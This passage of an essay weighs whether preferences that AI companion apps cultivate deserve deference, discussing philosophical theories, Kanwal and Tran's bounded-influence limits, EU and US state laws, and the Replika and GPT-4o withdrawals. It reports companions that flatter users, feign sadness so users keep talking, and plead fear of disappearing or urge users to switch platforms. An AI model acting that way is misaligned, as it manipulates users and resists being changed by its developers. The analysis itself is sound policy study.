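Weimer's second theory gives a similar answer. Weimer allows that a person can choose a preference without consciously selecting it, by getting a sense of the options and then drifting towards one. This fairly describes the first user's weeks with the app. Weimer also notes that someone could reflect on a preference that brainwashing had produced, so the test is whether the person could seriously consider having a different one. A user who thought hard about a friend's invitation before declining it probably could.

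Begon discusses a different proposal by the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who would distrust a preference that clashes with the rest of a person's life, including what makes them anxious or afraid. This test might identify users like the 23% in Kirk and colleagues' trial who came to want the AI more while enjoying it less. Begon objects that women who have absorbed everyday sexism may feel no such conflict. The same would be true of an app user whose enjoyment had grown along with the want.

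So the three main theories give the user's friends little reason to call the preference adaptive, although this does not show that the app benefits the user.

### More options for the housebound user

Begon argues that whether a preference is reliable depends on what someone uses it for. The same preference may be a good guide to a person's well-being but a bad guide to what society owes them. Begon gives the example of a disabled person who decides against university because the available institutions exclude or mistreat disabled students, but who would like to attend an accessible one. The decision is sensible and a friend should respect it, but a government should not cite it as proof that the person gave up higher education voluntarily.

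The housebound user's contentment is likewise a good reason not to interfere with their evenings with the app, but a bad reason for the local council to cancel a transport scheme. In cases like this, Begon thinks the state should respect the choice and provide the missing alternatives, after asking the people affected what those should be. Their views about what they would choose in better circumstances are as trustworthy as anyone's.

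Begon draws this distinction for well-being and justice, but by the same reasoning, friends could defer to the first user's want while the company leaves it out of its training data.

Widening the second user's options can be more respectful than questioning the want. The user has asked not to be questioned, and a council can offer transport to everyone entitled to it without asking what they do in the evenings or taking anything away from them. If the user then starts going out, the app was a substitute for doing so. If the user could comfortably go out but still chooses to stay in after thinking it over, the preference meets Terlazzo's standard for full deference.

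But a bus may be the wrong offer. The research that Shi cites found that older adults turned to AI because the people close to them were unavailable, or because they wanted to avoid being a burden or to protect their dignity. Transport doesn't help someone awake at three in the morning, and a volunteer visitor might make a proud person feel like more of a burden. A telephone group in which the user also supports other people might suit them better. The council could find this out by asking what would make it easier to see people, which is less intrusive than asking why the user likes a chatbot.

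If the user has deliberately learned not to care about company, new options may not be enough. Begon thinks such people may also need discussion that helps them see why an option could be valuable and that it is meant for people like them. But observers should not assume that a housebound person is unhappy. Begon cites growing evidence that disabled people rate their welfare no lower than non-disabled people do, and sometimes higher.

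Restricting the app before anything else is available could be cruel. Shi describes an "only option" dilemma, in which AI companions are most valuable when human support is out of reach, yet their safety features redirect users to other people or end the conversation. Users often take this as rejection. Advice to call a friend is of little use to someone who turned to the app because no friend was available.

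Shi also says that preferences formed with limited alternatives "cannot be treated as freely chosen". Khader would object to applying this to the housebound user, whose judgment is sound. On Begon's account, even if circumstances have limited the user's autonomy, the preference would still be a good guide to what the user needs tonight.

### Who could deliberate with a user

Users, relatives and designers would each bring a different idea of living well to the judgement. According to Shi, users may value an AI companion's comfort and constant availability, while relatives worry about dependence. Designers work towards what they can measure, in businesses that may put keeping users first.

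Under Khader's method, people who question a user's wants need more than good intentions. They must be willing to change their plans in response to what the user says. A daughter who has already decided that the user must give up the app is not deliberating with them, however gently she speaks. Khader similarly criticizes the idea that poor girls need outsiders to help them develop the "right" view of themselves.

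The best partner for the second user might be another housebound person or an advocate from a disability organisation. Neither gains anything from the app or controls the user's benefits, and either would know which schemes work in practice and could press the council for better ones. The first user's friends have a stake in the outcome, but they can be open about it. A friend who says "I miss you on Thursdays" gives the user a reason to go out without claiming to know what is wrong with staying in.

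An AI system can help someone deliberate even at night, and a person who fears being a burden may find it easier to talk to than a human adviser. But, as with Lang's personalised adviser, its questions could shape the user's answer. One model could also push a million users in the same direction, whereas human advisers' biases vary.

Researchers could test for part of this influence by randomly assigning 1,000 users to discuss their evenings with one of two versions of an AI adviser, both of which seem fair to outside reviewers. Suppose 60% of users conclude that the evenings are good for them after talking to the first version, compared with 40% after the second. Leaving aside chance differences between the groups, at least 20% of users would have reached a different conclusion with the other version. If the figure were 60% for both versions, the adviser might still have shaped the answers,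 because the versions could share a bias or push different users in opposite directions.

A conversation with an AI system also doesn't change the user's circumstances unless someone acts on the result. If a villager persuades Khader's official that the problem is storage, the official can build a grain store, but a chatbot can't provide a later bus when the housebound user explains that the last one leaves at six. An AI system could more safely do a narrower job, such as finding out which venues have step-free access and drafting a request to the council. The choice of venues would still influence the user, but an advocate could check the list for omissions.

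## Changing the AI system instead of judging the user

Asking whether a user endorses a want, how it arose or what else they could have chosen means examining the user. A regulator could examine the company instead. An inspector can condemn a grocer's rigged scales without forming any opinion of the customers. Similarly, an inspector could find that a companion app's training rewards it for changing what people want, without deciding whether the first user's fondness for the app is sound.

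Changing the AI system answers much of the feminist objection to discounting people's wants. A ban on manipulative training implies nothing about how well users reason, and it leaves them free to spend their evenings as they like. Nobody has to read the first user's conversations, and the housebound user doesn't have to justify anything. Because the ban covers the whole app, it doesn't stigmatise any individual. The evidence is also easier to get. A regulator who only wants to correct the app can rely on randomised trials, without knowing which users' wants the app changed.

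Changing the AI system can still involve judging users. Restricting a supplier can overrule its customers, as when a government bans cigarettes because it thinks people should not smoke. Rules against harmful influence also need an account of harm, which usually includes some view of how people should live. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, argue that relationships with AI agents should benefit users, respect their autonomy, show appropriate care and support their long-term flourishing. They add that agents should complement human relationships, not substitute for them. That suits the first user, but a substitute may be the best thing available to a housebound person awake at three in the morning.

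A standard can avoid some of this by covering only the company's methods. A rule against lying to users, or against making it hard to log off, doesn't require a theory of friendship. But such a standard will miss some influence. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warm manner increased people's desire for AI companionship, and an app can be warm without lying. To stop an honest app from having that effect, a regulator would have to say that the effect is bad for people.

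### Limiting how far a system may change people

The most direct approach is to train the system without rewarding it for shifting users' preferences. A company could stop using return visits as a reward, but users' ratings can reward the same behaviour, so it may also need to measure how preferences shift. Kanwal and Tran propose a way to measure this in *Constructive Alignment*, which treats the development of people's preferences as something to govern. They think an AI system cannot avoid influencing its users, because any design makes some things easier to do and, over time, easier to want. They therefore think the system should try to improve people's well-being, but only within limits on how it changes them.

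They suggest five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should approve of the result when they look back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** the system should not change preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate.
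- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

Bounded influence comes closest to a rule against cultivating wants. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under a baseline, such as having no system. It caps both the gap between the two at any moment and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

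In the earlier ten-week example, the user first rates an evening with friends 8 and an evening of chat 5, but ends up rating friends 3 and chat 9. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the gap between the two sets of ratings. If the company adds the two differences, the gap is 5 + 4 = 9. An assistant that suggests chat every week produces this gap from the third week onwards, so the total over those eight weeks is 8 × 9 = 72. Suppose the company allows a gap of at most 3 at any moment and a total of at most 20. The plan that changes the user then breaks both limits, even though it earned the higher score.

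Gradual influence is harder to catch. If the gap grows by 0.1 a week, it reaches only 1 after ten weeks, and the weekly gaps add up to 5.5. If the company keeps counting, the total passes the limit of 20 in week 20, and the gap passes the limit of 3 in week 31. But a company could restart the count every ten weeks, with the user's current ratings as the new baseline. It would then never break either limit, even though the user's ratings would have moved by 5.2 after a year.

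### Who sets the direction

Much therefore depends on who chooses the baseline, the period and the size of the allowance. Kanwal and Tran assign the design of the interaction to "designers and institutions". They describe these settings as modelling decisions that reflect moral commitments as well as facts, but offer no procedure for deciding whose commitments count.

No baseline is neutral. If the baseline is what the person would want without the system, the limits protect whatever wants the person already had, including those that deprivation produced. An assistant that persuaded the undernourished woman to want an equal share of the food would use up its allowance just as one that drew someone away from their friends would. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction, and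 that preserving people's agency may then require intervention. But someone has to decide whether the woman's preference is such a case, and regulating the company seemed to avoid that kind of diagnosis.

Some of the other limits would allow an app that had changed the user's standards. Reflective endorsement uses the preferences a person holds at the end of the period, and by then the first user approves of the evenings. Inner coherence has a different weakness. The first user wants to have a cosy evening and also to be a loyal friend. Kanwal and Tran would prefer to settle such a conflict in favour of the deeper commitment, but their formula only adds up the disagreement, so an app could satisfy it by making the user care less about loyalty.

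Kanwal and Tran's best reply is that every AI system already reflects choices of this kind, and that stating them openly lets other people dispute them. Outsiders can criticise a published allowance more easily than a reward signal they have never seen. They also want the requirements to grow with a system's influence, so a companion that remembers months of conversation would face stricter limits than a tool someone uses once.

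### When guidance becomes control

"Nudging" is a precedent for the idea that influence is unavoidable and that experts should therefore direct it well. A nudge changes what people do without changing their options. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends the practice partly by arguing that every choice has to be presented in some way, so some nudging is inevitable.

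In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Koralus (2025) argues that every choice has a setting, but that this doesn't mean someone must design it. All cities have a layout, for example, but many old ones grew without a planner. Koralus adds that a liberal government has to distinguish between what it does and what it allows, because there are many things it has no right to stop.

Koralus thinks AI makes the problem worse because it can tailor nudges to each person and apply them to almost any decision. People can argue about whether a sugary drink should carry a warning because they all see the same one, but they would have no such shared experience if every assistant nudged its user differently. A general notice that the AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be as useless as a cookie banner.

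Koralus also worries that central AI guidance could make it harder for societies to learn. Prices and scientific knowledge come from many people responding to their own circumstances and correcting one another. If one system filters everyone's choices through a single model of the world, people have fewer chances to discover that the model is wrong. The effect could reinforce itself, because people learn what they value partly by making decisions, and an assistant involved in most of those decisions could shape how they judge their choices, including the choice to keep using it. Koralus concludes that nudging on this scale could turn soft paternalism (guidance without force) into "a kind of soft totalitarianism".

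Some of the evidence Koralus cites makes this less likely. Researchers have struggled to find framing effects that make a significant difference, and one analysis found no evidence that nudges work once it allowed for journals' preference for positive results. A companion app has more opportunities to influence someone than a pension form does, because it talks to its user every evening and can adapt to the replies. Still, people's interest in AI companionship changed only modestly after a month in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The argument is best read as a warning about what many small influences could add up to.

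The objection also applies more strongly to some changes than to others. A company that trains its app to send users back to their friends is steering them towards a life it has chosen for them, even if its motives are kind. A rule that stops the app from disparaging those friends steers people much less, and users can debate it because it applies to all of them. Koralus instead proposes an AI system that asks open questions, as Socrates did, and leaves the answers to the user, although questions can also influence people.

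Uniform rules can still affect people differently. Koralus cites research in which warning labels on sugary drinks had little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people without that problem, who disliked the labels. Similarly, reminders to stop chatting might do little for the first user and annoy the housebound user, who has good reasons to continue.

### Exits, pauses and notices

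Making it easy to leave is among the least controversial of these measures. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about romantic relationships with AI. Some participants said that their companions resisted changes of subject or seemed reluctant to end a conversation. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a memo by the sponsor of a New York bill. The memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users try to leave, making the users feel guilty so they keep talking. A company can remove such behaviour without deciding how long anyone ought to stay. Neither invented user has a reason to object, since both can carry on for as long as they like.

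Pauses involve more judgment, because someone has to choose when they occur. A reminder every three hours would never reach a user who chats for two hours a night. An enforced pause could leave the housebound user alone for the evening, whereas a reminder would at worst annoy them.

Notices that a chatbot is not human help people who might be misled, but the participants in Lee and colleagues' study already knew this. One said she knew her companion was not human and did not love her back, and that she had no problem with that. She would learn something new from a notice that the company had trained the app to bring people back.

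### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act regulates the influencer through a general prohibition, which has applied since February 2025 and protects adults as well as children. An app violates it only if several conditions hold.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies only once a company has placed a system on the market, put it into service or used it. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover research and development before that point, including training. A regulator therefore could not use Article 5 to stop a company from testing a reward for return visits in the laboratory, and could act only once the resulting app was available.

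For the prohibition to apply, the system must also use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", according to the wording quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A companion that lied to users about its training would be a fairly clear case. Unplanned flattery that emerged from training is less clear because of the word "purposefully".

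Under the Act, the technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so the distortion can be unintended. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide differently than they otherwise would have. That would be very hard to establish for one user. But the ban also covers distortion of a group's behaviour, so a trial comparing two versions of an app could be useful evidence even if it did not identify any individual.

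Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, which again requires a judgment about users' lives. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect on emotional or social health after four weeks, and a company could cite results like theirs. Losing one's friends over a year might count as significant harm, but a regulator who relied on that would have to argue that contented users were worse off than they thought.

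Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. It could protect the housebound user from a company that took advantage of a disability, and the company would be at fault, not the user. But a company anxious to avoid liability might restrict the app for disabled people in general, which would treat their wants as suspect.

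The Commission's guidelines don't settle these questions. The law firm Freshfields points out that they are not binding, that they call for a case-by-case assessment, and that the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word.

### California and New York

American states have been more specific, but mainly about children. California passed its first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025. Early drafts, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The legislature dropped that requirement, which came closest to a rule against cultivating wants. The enacted law requires companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't human when a reasonable person might mistake it for one, and to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide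 and self-harm. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break.

A second law, SB 1119, became law on 10 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) shows that it replaces the earlier law's special duties towards minors with a broader system. From 1 July 2027, companies must assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must undergo independent audits. California's attorney general can obtain an audit report for cause, but the report then stays confidential, so researchers and users may never see it. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law, which OpenAI supported, also imposes time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

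Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a stricter law on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features", including flattery, claims to have a personal relationship with the user, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, the use of personal information from an earlier session, and encouraging users to isolate themselves or keep their conversations secret. New York's previous companion law, which took effect on 5 November 2025 according to AlgeriaTech, remains in place.

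| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Everyone | No manipulative technique that distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
| California SB 243 | In force, but SB 1119 deletes its special duties towards minors | Everyone | Notice where users might be misled, and a suicide and self-harm protocol |
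| California SB 1119 | Signed; assessments and audits begin on 1 July 2027 | Minors | Risk assessments, independent audits and time limits |
| New York S9051B | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Minors | None of the twelve "unsafe" features |

Restricting what companies may offer children is easier to defend, because few people think a twelve-year-old should have the final say on everything. But the two invented users are adults. S9051B lets a New York company flatter a user as much as it likes once it has established that the user is an adult, and neither California law forbids companies from cultivating an adult's wants.

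The New York law will still affect adults, because a company must withhold the listed features until it has determined that a user is not a minor. Brinsa concludes that everyone gets the child's version until they prove they are adults. Under the law's interim rules, a user's word that they are an adult is not enough, although companies must offer at least one method of checking age that does not rely on government identification or that preserves anonymity. Until the housebound user completes a check, the app could not ask how yesterday's hospital appointment went, which is a small burden but one imposed by a rule aimed at minors.

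Broad definitions can also turn a rule about methods into a ban on the product. On the same day as SB 1119, California's governor signed a law that bars "addictive" social media features for users under 16. According to Lecher, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the definition was so broad that the law would effectively keep those users off social media.

### When companies took companions away

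Two companies have already withdrawn something that many users wanted from an AI companion. Both cases show what can happen when a company changes the system and leaves users to cope, though neither was a planned test of regulation.

In 2023, an update to the companion app Replika added safeguards against erotic role play and changed the underlying language model. Gabriel and colleagues write that it reportedly devastated many users, who felt that their partners had become less human. One compared the change to a lobotomy. The following month, the company let people who had joined before February 2023 return to the earlier version, and its chief executive acknowledged that the abrupt change had hurt them.

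In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. On 7 August it released GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with little warning. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the decision, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. On a service with 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people.

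Lee and colleagues collected their data between October and December 2025, after the restoration and before the final retirement. Some participants thought GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity. People described their companions as "silenced" or "censored", and some felt they had lost a safe place to talk. Others liked the change, including one who said the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Discussion on the Reddit forum had been growing slightly more positive before GPT-5 arrived, and then began to grow less positive. That analysis had no comparison group, so other events may have contributed. The researchers recruited participants largely through communities devoted to AI companions, where people who lost interest easily are unlikely to appear.

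None of the 13 people interviewed had set out to find a romantic partner in an AI system. Most began with work, writing or curiosity. Their wants therefore developed through use, but people also come to love colleagues through working with them. Six said their companions met emotional needs that the people around them did not, and five had human partners. Several credited the relationship with helping them manage their emotions or work through past trauma.

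The distress was real, but it does not show whether the companions were good for people. Participants described messages from some companions that expressed panic or fear of disappearing, or urged users to move to another platform. These messages may have strengthened users' wish to keep the companions, so the protests may partly reflect the systems' influence.

### Whether users had a realistic replacement

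In response to early marriage, Khader proposed that an option should be taken away only if people get a realistic replacement and recognise it as one. The condition fits companion apps reasonably well, because in both cases outsiders may underestimate what the option provides.

GPT-5 met the condition for people who found it clearer and less flattering, but not for those who wanted GPT-4o's personality, no matter how much better the new model was at other tasks. The updated Replika did not meet it for the many users who no longer recognised their partners. Khader would ask an official to find out first what each person would accept as a substitute, and neither company did this.

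Many people made their own replacements by copying records of their conversations and their instructions into Claude, Grok, Gemini or a model on their own computer. One participant said that her companion on Grok still said the same things, though perhaps less poetically. Others doubted that the companion would survive the move. This option requires technical skill and a company that permits such relationships. Some participants chose Grok partly because it had fewer safeguards, so a restriction intended to protect people may have led them to a system with less protection. Lee and colleagues question whether restricting access is the best approach, given that people were determined to get around it.

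Gabriel and colleagues recommend that developers say clearly how long a product will last and let users take their data with them. Both measures would make switching to another product more realistic. But the first user would still have the same want after switching, and the next company would receive a detailed record of what keeps them talking.

### People who already hold the want

Replika's compromise let existing users who had formed an attachment keep the feature but never gave it to new users, who therefore could not come to depend on it. This fits Terlazzo's point that the same preference can be good for someone who already has it and bad from the standpoint of someone who could still develop another. OpenAI instead restored access only for subscribers, although free users could be just as attached.

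If existing users could keep the old version, the model would go on flattering the people it had influenced most, and the company would go on collecting their fees. The company could instead correct the app gradually. If it secretly made the app a little less warm each week, it would be bypassing its users' judgment, as Malcolm does when he buys up his brother's cigarettes. If it announced the change, some users would spend the remaining weeks dreading it. Letting each user set the pace would be more respectful, but the most attached users might never begin.

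Enforcement can cause the same loss. Under the New York law, a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and Levy lists shutting down the chatbot among the possible penalties. If the company broke the law in its dealings with children, such an order could also take the companion away from the housebound user, who has done nothing wrong and may have no one else to talk to in the evenings. A court could reduce the harm by giving users time to copy their records and the local council time to arrange visits or transport, but the law doesn't require it to.

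Suppose the company stops rewarding return visits and removes the flattery. New users are safer, but the first user still prefers the app, and their friends have drifted away. The company can avoid judging that preference by leaving everyone's ratings out of its training, but a friend wondering whether to visit on Thursday has to decide whether to accept the preference or try to change it.
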